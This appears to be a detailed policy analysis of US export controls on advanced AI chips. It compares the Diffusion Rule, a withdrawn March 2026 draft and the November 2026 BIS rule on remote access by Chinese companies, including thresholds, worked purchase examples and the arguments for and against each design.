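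The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS announces otherwise. To keep it, they must become "U.S. companies" by that date or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the rule does not define what becoming a US company means. The other eight companies have no such deadline.

BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a group of close partners that the 2023 chip controls exempt. It kept the license requirement for buyers not on the list, and for the most powerful chips it did so by relying on the worldwide requirement that the Diffusion Rule had added to the regulations. This is surprising because BIS had announced fourteen months earlier that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and had presented the UAE agreement as the alternative.

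The UAE rule also did not need a full OIRA review, the stage at which the March draft had failed, because it counted as "not significant" under Executive Order 12866. BIS expected the rule to reduce license applications by about 50 a year.

Morgan Lewis expects the rule to be a template if the United States treats other Gulf states or strategic partners similarly. It also reports that Under Secretary Kessler told Congress on July 14, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register, that the administration no longer intended to replace the Diffusion Rule and would focus on new rulemaking instead.

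## The rule adopted in November 2026

On November 19, 2026, eight months after Commerce withdrew its draft, BIS put a narrower rule into effect. It repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide license requirement, and added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also restricted the supply of chips to foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, a restriction BIS had considered since 2023. In the rule, BIS writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence", as a 2026 executive order required.

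### From March to November

For several months after the withdrawal, BIS dealt with narrower problems. At the end of May it told exporters that Chinese-owned companies outside China still needed licenses. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap in the rules. In July BIS eased the rules for the UAE, and Under Secretary Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the Diffusion Rule. After these steps, a Chinese company could still rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy.

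By late August the administration was working on that problem. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* summarizes a report by The Information, a technology news site, about a planned rule on remote access through Thailand and Singapore. Commerce was considering showing the plan to trade groups as early as September. The plan dealt with Chinese customers of foreign data centers, while the Diffusion Rule and the March 2026 draft both dealt with who could buy chips anywhere in the world, so it only loosely fits the Tom's Hardware headline's description of a "cut-down AI diffusion rule".

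The rule BIS issued went further than the plan reported in August. Its remote-access control applies to data centers in any foreign country, and its new license requirement for shipments covers Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil as well as Thailand and Singapore.

In mid-November, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process and suggested that the rule could help Commerce answer its critics. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company in the news at the time, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press story. The August report shows that officials had been working on remote access for months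 by then.

#### Who wrote the rule

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House, wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

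BIS did not explain the arrangement in the press release. It may have wanted to distance itself from the rule, or to show that the rule had support elsewhere in the government. The arrangement may also help explain why this rule survived and the March 2026 draft did not. The draft came from Commerce and met objections in the White House, but White House security staff helped write the November rule.

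BIS also gave the rule a new file number, RIN 0694-AK50, even though the rule repeals most of the Diffusion Rule. The March 2026 draft had used the Diffusion Rule's number. The new number fits Kessler's statement in July that the administration would turn to new rulemaking.

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, puts the rule at 132 pages, about the reported length of the draft.

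### What BIS repealed and what it kept

For eighteen months before the repeal, the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, but BIS did not enforce most of it. BIS removed the worldwide license requirement and several license exceptions. The general rule for most countries, including Germany, India and Poland, is again the headquarters test from 2023, so most buyers there need no license.

BIS also removed 4E091, the control list entry for the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. An American developer no longer needs a license under that entry to store such weights in India or Singapore, though restrictions on particular users and uses still apply.

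BIS writes in its summary of the rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The caps were never enforced, but BIS had relied on the Diffusion Rule's text twice in 2026, in its May guidance on Chinese-owned companies and in the UAE rule.

The November 2026 rule keeps two parts of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster. One is the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception, which lets chips pass through factories, assemblers and warehouses without individual licenses. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand all have electronics factories, and a license requirement without the exception could have interrupted the production of chips and servers bound for the United States. The exception would have had little use if BIS had gone back to the 2023 country list.

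The other is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which BIS needs for the remote-access control. Without it, BIS might have no authority over chips shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Norway that has Chinese customers.

The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes a separate foreign direct product rule for model weights. That rule no longer applies to anything because 4E091 no longer exists.

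### Licenses for five more countries

BIS requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil because it considers these countries to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Officials review applications case by case, according to the Associated Press. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to this list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

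The requirement does not apply to chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the shipments are reported. Stan writes that the American companies must file monthly reports. But Morrison Foerster says that whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must report, which is probably more accurate.

Amazon can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, but a Malaysian or Japanese competitor there needs one. The Diffusion Rule had treated Japanese and American companies more alike, since both could qualify for universal VEU status. The new exclusion is closer to Secretary Lutnick's 2025 suggestion that allies could have chips if American companies ran the data centers, although it applies in only five countries.

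The table shows the general license requirements for the most restricted chips since November 19. It leaves out the UAE, which has its own list of approved buyers.

| Where the chips go | US-headquartered buyer | Buyer headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau | Any other buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | License | License | License |
| Other countries on the 2023 list | License | License | License |
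| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | No license, with reporting | License | License |
| Everywhere else | No license | License | No license |

Whether a buyer needs a license depends on its ultimate parent as well as its own headquarters. A buyer in one of the "No license" cells can still need a license if it plans to rent computing power to Chinese companies.

BIS also threatened to penalize countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. The penalties it listed were import restrictions, new license requirements, a lower status in the export control system, and action against foreign companies, including adding them to the Entity List of foreign organizations that need special licenses. The March 2026 draft would reportedly have required governments to give assurances before large shipments, while the November rule requires no assurances in advance but governments could face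 penalties later.

### The remote-access control

A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center will provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Under US export regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS expects data centers, foundries and exporters to investigate their customers, including whether they have indirect Chinese owners.

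The control depends on where a data center's customers are based, so it can apply to a data center in Malaysia, Norway or Japan. Johnson, however, places the affected data centers in arms-embargoed countries.

#### Why the control is on chips

BIS had long held that renting out computing power is not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A customer who uses a remote computer receives no hardware and, if the provider sets up the service properly, no controlled software or technology.

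Some members of Congress thought BIS needed new powers to deal with this. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items. The Senate had not passed the bill when BIS issued its rule. Tom's Hardware had reported doubts in August about whether Commerce had the authority to act.

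BIS clearly has the power to regulate the supply of chips, and it dealt with the problem by regulating that supply according to how the data center will use the chips. Wiley concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the old position on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it.

The control does not seem to cover data centers in the United States. Delivering chips from California to Texas is not an export, and BIS's summary mentions only "overseas data centers". A Chinese company could apparently still rent a cluster in the United States, unless other restrictions apply.

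#### The threshold of 12 million TPP

Computing power counts as significant above 12 million TPP. In H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,825 ≈ 758 H100s

The threshold is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that a buyer could have received each year under the Diffusion Rule's small-order exception. It is also far below what a developer needs to train a frontier model. Under the same assumptions as for the Diffusion Rule's limits, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

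A low threshold makes more sense if BIS also wants to limit how Chinese companies run existing models. BIS justifies the rule by saying that "training or running" advanced models could support weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation. The Diffusion Rule's conditions on cloud providers covered only the training of models above its weight threshold. The November rule is therefore stricter than the Diffusion Rule for Chinese customers of foreign data centers.

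It is less clear how the threshold applies to several customers. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", whereas Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If five unrelated Chinese companies each rented 200 H100s from the same data center, each would use about 3.2 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they would use 15.8 million.

#### Linked data centers

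An operator could try to stay under the threshold by spreading its Chinese customers across several sites. BIS therefore adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

For example, an operator might rent a Chinese company 400 H100s in Malaysia and another 400 in Indonesia. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP. Neither reaches the threshold on its own, but if the sites are linked, the total is 12.7 million and the supplier needs a license. Cloud companies usually connect their data centers to move work between them, so many companies' sites could count as one. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

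The definition seems to leave a gap for a customer who rents from several unrelated operators. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten operators would have 7,000 in total, although no single site would pass the threshold. It would struggle to train one large model on chips so far apart, but it could run existing models on them.

#### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show each customer, because it does not think they pose the same security threat. A Chinese video app could presumably keep renting chips in Singapore to select videos for its users.

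The same chips can also train a language model, so an operator would have to know what its customer is running to rely on the exemption. Cloud providers do not always know this.

#### Existing data centers and the 90-day deadline

The control also covers chips that a data center already has. US export regulations treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a kind of transfer, which can require a license. If a Thai data center bought chips for local customers and later rents more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, its owner or operator has to apply for a license, even if it had no part in the original export.

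A data center that was already providing this much computing power to such companies before BIS published the rule has 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if it wants to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". That threat would be more serious for an operator that needs to keep buying American chips than for one that already has all the chips it needs.

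Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". BIS's approach is most open to challenge on this point, because a data center that already has its chips and customers may have made no new shipment or change for BIS to license.

The 90 days apply only to these existing services. BIS allowed a separate, conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way.

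#### How officials will review applications

BIS calls the control "a logical extension" of the license requirement for selling chips to Chinese-owned companies, but it reviews remote-access applications case by case. A Chinese-owned company that wants to buy the chips for its own data center in Malaysia generally faces a presumption of denial. Officials could therefore let a Chinese company rent chips that they would not let it buy. This difference has some justification, because an operator can cut off a customer's access, but the US government cannot easily recover chips that have been sold.

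### Stricter checks at chip factories

BIS also tightened the rule for foundries and companies that package finished chips. If an advanced chip's designer is not on BIS's approved or authorized lists, the chip is presumed to be in the most restricted group, and BIS removed some of the ways these companies could overcome that presumption. The remaining ways depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

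The new country requirement closes part of the gap that McGuire and Warren pointed out, because a foundry now needs a license to ship such chips to an unfamiliar company in Singapore. But India is not on the new list, so a front company there could still receive the chips without a license if it hid its Chinese ownership well enough.

### First reactions

In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, calls the rule "an important step" and says America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". But a Chinese company can still rent chips below the threshold, and above it with a license.

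Singapore, one of the five countries, responded cautiously. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported on November 17 that the country was reviewing the controls.

Morrison Foerster wrote that companies had generally expected some of the changes, but that the unexpected ones would have "major implications for a broad set of industries". It suggested that companies comment on the 12 million TPP threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power across sites. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, about a month before the deadline for existing data centers.

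## The same chip purchases under each set of rules

The Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 rule set their limits in total processing performance (TPP), while press accounts of the March 2026 draft give its thresholds as numbers of Nvidia GB300s. In the same unit, the draft's top threshold was about 15 times the Diffusion Rule's standard three-year allocation for a whole Tier 2 country. The effect on a buyer also depended on where it was based and what it had to do to get permission.

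### The thresholds in one unit

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. For the GB300, Nvidia lists about 15,000 trillion operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic, again leaving out the higher rate for data with many zeros:

15,000 × 4 = 60,000

*The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) gets almost the same result from SemiAnalysis data. It converts a country's allocation of 790 million TPP into 13,192 GB300s, or about 59,900 TPP each.

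By this measure, one GB300 equals about 3.8 H100s. The regulations count a chip's best result, and the GB300 does best in 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mainly to run finished models. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is more common in training, Nvidia rates it at about 2,500 trillion operations per second, two and a half times the H100's rate.

The draft's lowest threshold, 1,000 GB300s, was more than twice the Diffusion Rule's yearly limit for small orders:

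1,000 × 60,000 = 60 million TPP

60 million ÷ 26.9 million ≈ 2.2

The top threshold, 200,000 GB300s, compares as follows with the standard country allocation and with the highest ceiling for a national validated end user (VEU):

200,000 × 60,000 = 12 billion TPP

12 billion ÷ 790 million ≈ 15.2

12 billion ÷ 5.064 billion ≈ 2.4

| Threshold | TPP | H100s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule: small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 448 |
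| Diffusion Rule: country allocation, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 13,200 |
| Diffusion Rule: country allocation with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 26,300 |
| Diffusion Rule: national VEU ceiling, early 2026 | 1.90 billion | 120,000 | 31,650 |
| Diffusion Rule: national VEU ceiling, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 84,400 |
| March 2026 draft: upper end of small orders | 60 million | 3,800 | 1,000 |
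| March 2026 draft: figure reported for government assurances | 6 billion | 379,000 | 100,000 |
| March 2026 draft: top threshold | 12 billion | 758,000 | 200,000 |
| November 2026 rule: computing power rented to Chinese companies | 12 million | 758 | 200 |

The Diffusion Rule's allocations and VEU ceilings were caps, while the draft's thresholds were reportedly levels at which a buyer had to meet more conditions. The November 2026 threshold limits what a data center can rent out, not what it can buy. It equals exactly 200 GB300s but not a round number of H100s, so BIS may have chosen it with the newer chip in mind.

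The conversions for the draft assume that a "GB300" is a single processor, as the press used the name. If BIS meant Nvidia's module of two processors, the draft's figures would double. The draft's thresholds would also have become stricter as chips improved. Harithas cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that AI hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years. At that rate, about 100,000 of the chips on sale two years later would have reached the top threshold. The press accounts do not mention a schedule for raising that threshold.

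The buyers in the five purchases below want GB300s, have no Chinese owners and, except for the American company, plan to use the chips in their own countries. The examples show how the Diffusion Rule would have applied if BIS had enforced its license requirements from May 15, 2025, the compliance date GAO gives.

### An Indian start-up buying 500 GB300s

This order has a TPP of 30 million, slightly more than the Diffusion Rule let a buyer receive in a year without a license. The start-up could have received 448 chips after signing a certification, or 432 if it bought only full racks. The limit reset each January, so the start-up could have received six racks in December and a seventh a few weeks later. The exporter would have had to notify BIS before shipping even one rack.

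The start-up could also have leased chips. According to the text in AGORA, a company headquartered in a Tier 1 country could own chips and count them against the small-order limit of the business operating them. An American company could therefore have supplied the start-up even after using up its own limit.

The start-up would have needed a license to get all 500 chips at once. BIS would have approved it by default as long as India's allocation had room, and the order would have used about 4% of that allocation. BIS would generally have licensed no more chips than the purchase order listed. The Indian government would not have had to take part, and licensing officials would have had little discretion until the allocation ran out.

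The March draft reportedly had a higher limit for small orders, but its exemption required software that kept the chips from forming a cluster. A company that wants 500 GB300s to train a model has to connect them, so it could not have used the exemption and would have needed a license. Capacity describes the review for that license as fairly quick.

Alper and Nellis give no minimum order size for the government assurances requirement, so read literally, even the start-up would have had to ask the Indian government for help. BIS more likely meant the requirement to apply only above the small-order threshold, but the reports do not confirm this.

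Under the November 2026 rule, the start-up needs no license and has no quantity limit. This would change if it planned to rent more than 200 of its 500 chips to Chinese companies.

### A French company buying 50,000 GB300s

The French order is a hundred times larger, but the Diffusion Rule would have required less of the buyer. The company would have signed one certification, and its supplier would have sent BIS a copy because the order was well above the reporting threshold of about 4,200 GB300s. The company would not have needed a license, faced a limit or had to involve the French government.

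Without BIS's permission, however, it could not rent the chips to companies from outside Tier 1 to train models above the rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. With 50,000 GB300s running at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, such a model would take a little over three weeks:

2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 50,000 = 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁹) = 2 million seconds, or about 23 days

The restriction would therefore have mattered to a cloud company that rented out large clusters, but not to a carmaker using the chips for its own research.

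Under the draft, the same buyer would have had much more work to do, because it would have needed preclearance and then a license. According to Alper and Nellis, the French government would also have had to give assurances, but according to Wallstreetcn, it would not. Neither account includes an investment requirement for an order of this size.

Officials would apparently have chosen which other conditions to attach. The company could not have counted on getting its chips by a particular date, which matters when it also has to sign contracts for land and electricity.

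Since November 2026, the company has again been able to buy the chips without a license. But if it rents more than 200 of them (0.4% of the total) to Chinese companies, its supplier needs a license. Buying finished servers from a European manufacturer would not avoid this requirement. US export rules often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that suppliers cannot use that exemption if they know the chips will serve Chinese companies above the threshold.

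### An Indian company buying 100,000 GB300s

The Diffusion Rule had no single authorization large enough for this order. The order has a TPP of 6 billion, more than seven times India's standard allocation. As a national VEU, the company could have had 84,400 GB300s in India by 2027, 15,600 short of the order.

It could have tried to buy the rest under an ordinary license. But 15,600 chips is more than India's whole standard allocation, so the Indian government would first have had to give assurances to get the allocation raised. The regulation also caps a national VEU's "installed base" in a country without specifying whether that includes chips received by other routes, so BIS would have had to decide whether the licensed chips counted.

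The company could more easily have built part of the project elsewhere. Each national VEU approval had its own ceiling, so from the third quarter of 2026 the company could have put 50,000 chips in India and 50,000 in Indonesia. It could also have applied for a license to build in France, where no country allocation applied. Under Perkins Coie's reading of the review policy, BIS would have approved that application by default.

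All of this would have depended on how officials judged the company's security and ties to China. Harithas writes that BIS "strongly encouraged" Tier 2 companies to get government assurances before they sought approval from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy.

Under the March draft, which had no reported ceiling, the company could at least have applied to put all 100,000 chips in India. It would have needed preclearance, a license and, according to Alper and Nellis, assurances from the Indian government. The order exactly matches the 100,000-chip figure they reported, so BIS might have required more for a slightly larger order.

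The order is well below the 200,000 chips at which the draft rule would reportedly have started requiring matching investment. But Alper and Nellis write that the proposal would have given the administration "ample leverage" to negotiate investments as it decided how many chips each country could have. Officials could have asked India for investment during talks on an order below that threshold, even if the rule did not require it.

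The company can buy the chips without a license under the November 2026 rule. Its main risk is that the Commerce Secretary could add India to the list of higher-risk countries, and later deliveries would then need licenses. A company that receives 100,000 chips over several years would have to plan for that possibility.

### A British company buying 250,000 GB300s

This order has a TPP of 15 billion, equivalent to that of nearly 950,000 H100s. It would fill a data center of about half a gigawatt, based on Soliman's estimate of 500,000 chips per gigawatt.

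The Diffusion Rule would have treated it the same way as the French order. Limits would have applied only if the company wanted to move some of the chips to Tier 2 countries. As a universal VEU owning 250,000 GB300s, it could have had up to 62,500 in Tier 2 countries, with no more than 17,500 in any one of them.

The March draft would have affected this buyer the most. The order is above the top threshold, so the company could not have completed the purchase on its own. The British government might have had to give security guarantees, arrange investment in American AI infrastructure, or both.

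The cost of a matching investment is also uncertain, but it would have been large. Harithas puts the price of 50,000 H100s at about $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. At that price, 250,000 chips would cost $6.25 billion, and GB300s are more expensive. A dollar-for-dollar match, whether the company or the government paid it, would therefore have exceeded $6.25 billion even if BIS counted only the chips.

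By Wallstreetcn's account, the company might have avoided these conditions by putting half of the chips in Norway. Alper and Nellis refer to "exports of 200,000 chips or more", which doesn't make clear whether BIS would have counted the two sites together. For an order of this size, that distinction could have been worth billions of dollars.

In November 2026, BIS left this purchase free of any license requirement or size limit. The British government does not have to promise anything, though BIS has threatened to penalize countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. The 200-chip threshold for Chinese customers also applies, and it does not rise with the size of the data center.

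### A US cloud company placing 100,000 GB300s in Malaysia

Under the Diffusion Rule, the answer depended on how much computing power the company already had. A universal VEU could put 7% of its total in Malaysia, so to have 100,000 GB300s there it would have needed:

6 billion ÷ 0.07 ≈ 85.7 billion TPP

That is about 1.4 million GB300s or 5.4 million H100s, probably more than any company owned when BIS issued the rule. A smaller company could have applied to be a national VEU in Malaysia, but the 2027 ceiling of 84,400 was also too low.

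An ordinary license was a less certain option because a US company in Malaysia fell under two passages of the text reproduced by AGORA. One sets a presumption of approval for companies headquartered in Tier 1 countries, and the other limits licenses for chips going to countries such as Malaysia. According to BIS's published answers, chips bought under ordinary licenses counted against the host country's allocation, which suggests that the limit applied. If it did, the company could have received at most about 13,200 GB300s this way, or twice as many if Malaysia gave assurances, and only if nobody else in Malaysia had used the allocation.

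Under its own rule, BIS could not demand more than the published requirements when it first approved a company as a universal VEU, but it could set additional conditions for entering a particular country. The Malaysian government did not have to approve the project. However, if Malaysia and the United States had an arrangement on chips and either government cancelled it, BIS could have withdrawn the company's permission to operate in Malaysia.

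The reports on the March draft are least informative about this purchase. Capacity writes that American cloud companies would have needed the same licenses as foreign ones. If so, and if only foreign firms needed government assurances, the company would have needed preclearance and a license but no assurances from Malaysia. The order was too small to trigger the reported investment condition, and it is unclear how that condition would have applied to a company that already built most of its data centers in the United States.

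Under the November 2026 rule, the cloud company can buy all 100,000 chips without a license because it is American, as long as the supplier files the required reports.

The company would still need to track how many chips it rents to its Chinese customers. The threshold is 200 GB300s, or 0.2% of this order, and chips it rents to them in linked data centers in other foreign countries also count toward that threshold.

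### How quantity and procedure changed

The March draft was looser than the Diffusion Rule on quantity for Tier 2 buyers and stricter on procedure for allies. The Indian company could have applied for 100,000 chips in India, which the Diffusion Rule did not allow under any single authorization. The French company would have needed preclearance and a license instead of just signing a form. As far as the reports show, both companies would have followed the same procedure under the draft, though officials could have attached different conditions.

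A Tier 2 buyer could have had a better chance of getting chips under the Diffusion Rule, which had a cap, than under the draft, which had no reported cap. Suppose an Indian company had wanted 10,000 GB300s, with a combined TPP of 600 million. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS would have approved the company's license by default if most of India's allocation was still available. Under the draft, the application might have faced case-by-case review, with no presumption of approval.

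None of the five buyers needs a license under the November 2026 rule unless it serves Chinese companies above the threshold. But a Malaysian start-up that wanted 500 GB300s now needs a license for even one chip. The Diffusion Rule would have let it buy 448 a year without a license. The November rule is more permissive than the Diffusion Rule for most of the world, but stricter for small local buyers in the five countries BIS singled out.

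The table compares the general terms of the three rules. It leaves out the separate list of approved buyers in the United Arab Emirates.

| | Diffusion Rule | March 2026 draft, according to press accounts | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | Companies from 18 allies exempt at home and in other Tier 1 countries after signing a certification | No general exemption reported; preclearance and a license for orders above 1,000 GB300s | No license for buyers in the 18 allies, unless they have Chinese owners or serve Chinese companies above the threshold |
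| Quantity limits | None for allies at home; for Tier 2, 448 GB300s per buyer per year without a license, about 13,200 per country under licenses through 2027, and up to 84,400 per national VEU | No ceiling reported; more conditions for larger orders | None on purchases; license needed to supply data centers that rent more than 200 GB300s to Chinese companies |
| Foreign government involvement | None for allies; assurances could double a Tier 2 country's allocation and help companies become national VEUs | Assurances for orders up to 100,000 chips in one account; security commitments only above 200,000 in another | No assurances required; possible penalties for governments that tolerate evasion |
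| Investment in the United States | None | Matching investment from about 200,000 GB300s; unclear whether security guarantees could replace it | None |
| US cloud companies | Universal VEU status, with at least half of computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country | Unclear whether they had an easier route | No license in the five higher-risk countries if suppliers report; licenses still needed in countries on the 2023 list |
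| Model weights | License for closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, with exceptions | Not covered in the draft Reuters saw | Control repealed |
| Legal status | In the regulations from January 2025 to November 2026; caps never enforced | Under White House review from February 26 to March 13, 2026; never published or binding | In force since November 19, 2026; open for comment until January 19, 2027 |

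## The arguments for and against each design

The Diffusion Rule put its main limits on buyers outside the 18 allies, while the March 2026 draft would reportedly have put its heaviest conditions on large buyers anywhere, so critics of the two often made opposite complaints. Most of the detailed criticism is of the Diffusion Rule, because BIS published it and took comments for four months, whereas outsiders knew the draft only from press accounts.

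### Exempting allies or licensing everyone

Exempting allies lets officials spend more time on riskier buyers. Several departments would have to review an application from a German carmaker, and they would probably learn little from it, because Germany already has its own measures against diversion.

Deciding who counts as an ally is difficult. The European Commission objected to the Diffusion Rule on the day it came out. Its *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* described the European Union as "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". BIS had put 17 of the 27 member states in Tier 2, and members of the European Parliament complained that this split the EU's single market, according to the Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025).

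Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a German company using the exception for allies had to promise not to pass its chips to a Polish company without BIS's permission, although goods normally move freely between the two countries. A Polish company's data center in Germany did not qualify for the exception. The Baltic governments raised the same problem in their *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* and added that the rule could hold back their AI industries.

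The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the trade group for US chipmakers, complained that BIS had "inexplicably" left more than twenty NATO allies out of Tier 1, though the correct number is 19. The association wanted BIS to use its existing groups of closer partners, A:5 and A:6. Using these groups would have been simpler and would have satisfied Poland, but A:5 includes India, through which investigators have traced smuggled chips, and A:6 includes Singapore, for which BIS now requires licenses because of the risk of diversion.

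Harithas, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), suspects that BIS also judged how well each government could enforce export controls. That would explain why some loyal allies were left out of the exemption, but BIS never told them what they had to improve. He proposes publishing the requirements for moving up a tier and adding an intermediate tier for countries with large AI investments. These changes would have kept the exemption while addressing much of the European complaint.

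Defenders of the tiers could reply that few Tier 2 countries were likely to develop frontier models anyway. Harithas answers that telling a country it will probably fail to develop them is different from forbidding it to try. He also notes that some Tier 2 countries gained, since the Diffusion Rule let buyers in the Gulf and Central Asia get small quantities of chips without a license.

As far as the press accounts show, the draft exempted no country, which would have avoided these disputes and made it harder for a smuggler to set up a front company in an exempt country. Saif Khan, who worked on national security under President Biden and later joined the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Alper and Nellis that the draft could help the government deal with diversion to China and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he considered the license requirements "overly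 broad" because they applied globally.

The evidence on smuggling routes supports Khan's objection. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The largest alleged schemes also ran through Southeast Asia. Smugglers could move to Germany or Japan if Southeast Asia became too difficult. That possibility justifies watching those countries and adding requirements if the trade shifts, but it is a weak reason to make every large buyer there apply for a license now.

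### Published caps or case-by-case decisions

A published cap lets a buyer work out in advance how many chips it can get. This matters for data centers, whose owners often borrow heavily and need customers soon after construction. Harithas warns that even a short wait for approval can leave an owner with loan payments and no revenue. He was writing about the Diffusion Rule's validated end user (VEU) approvals, but the draft's preclearance would create the same problem.

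The Semiconductor Industry Association agreed that companies needed simple rules, but thought BIS had set the caps badly. Every Tier 2 country had the same allocation of about 49,900 H100s, which is one chip for roughly every 29,000 people in India and every 14 in Luxembourg. The association also expected companies to apply early and for more chips than they needed, partly to block competitors. BIS had tried to prevent this by requiring purchase orders and limiting most licenses to a year, but companies with genuine orders would still have had to race each other to apply.

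The association also warned that one large cloud company could use up a country's whole allocation. This warning is less convincing, because the largest American cloud companies had good reason to become universal VEUs, whose chips would not have counted toward the allocation. The association objected to universal VEU status too, because it thought the status would create a "global oligopoly" of a few large providers.

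Fixed caps also allow fewer chips as products improve, and the computing power of some association members' products had risen nearly fourfold in two years. Raising the caps on a set schedule would solve this problem and keep them predictable.

The AI developer Anthropic supported the Diffusion Rule in April 2025, but wanted to let Tier 2 countries with secure data centers get more chips through agreements with the United States. Nvidia had called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Senate Republicans also criticized it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

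Nazak Nikakhtar, who carried out the duties of BIS's under secretary in Trump's first term, favors deciding on each buyer individually. In *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation republished by Transport Topics, she praises the decision to replace national caps with stricter, confidential terms for each buyer, as in the Saudi and UAE agreements. Officials can then demand more from a company with Chinese business partners than from one without any, whereas a national cap applies equally to both until it is used up.

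The confidentiality she praises prevents a buyer from seeing what terms BIS gave a competitor or what would satisfy officials next time. Individual decisions also require an agency that can make them quickly, and BIS's ability to do so was already in doubt when it wrote the draft.

#### How long licenses take

In a July 29 letter, Senator Warren accused the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) of slowing its work "to a trickle", comparing an average processing time of 62 days in 2025 with 38 days in 2023 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 gives the same 62-day average but compares it with 60 days in 2024. BIS adds that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews in 2025, and that the average was still well below the legal benchmark of 90 days.

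By this measure, most of the slowdown came before President Trump returned to office. But the average covers only applications that BIS has processed. An application that has waited a year does not raise the average until BIS decides it, so the figure can look normal while a backlog grows. Warren asked BIS how many applications it had received and how many it had processed, which would help show the size of the backlog.

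Companies report much longer waits. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* presents an early 2026 survey of 31 exporters, about two thirds of them in the semiconductor industry.

| Source | Period | Time for a license | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Fiscal year 2023 | 38 days on average | All kinds of goods |
| BIS | 2024 | 60 days on average | All kinds of goods |
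| BIS | 2025 | 62 days on average | All kinds of goods, about 30,500 applications |
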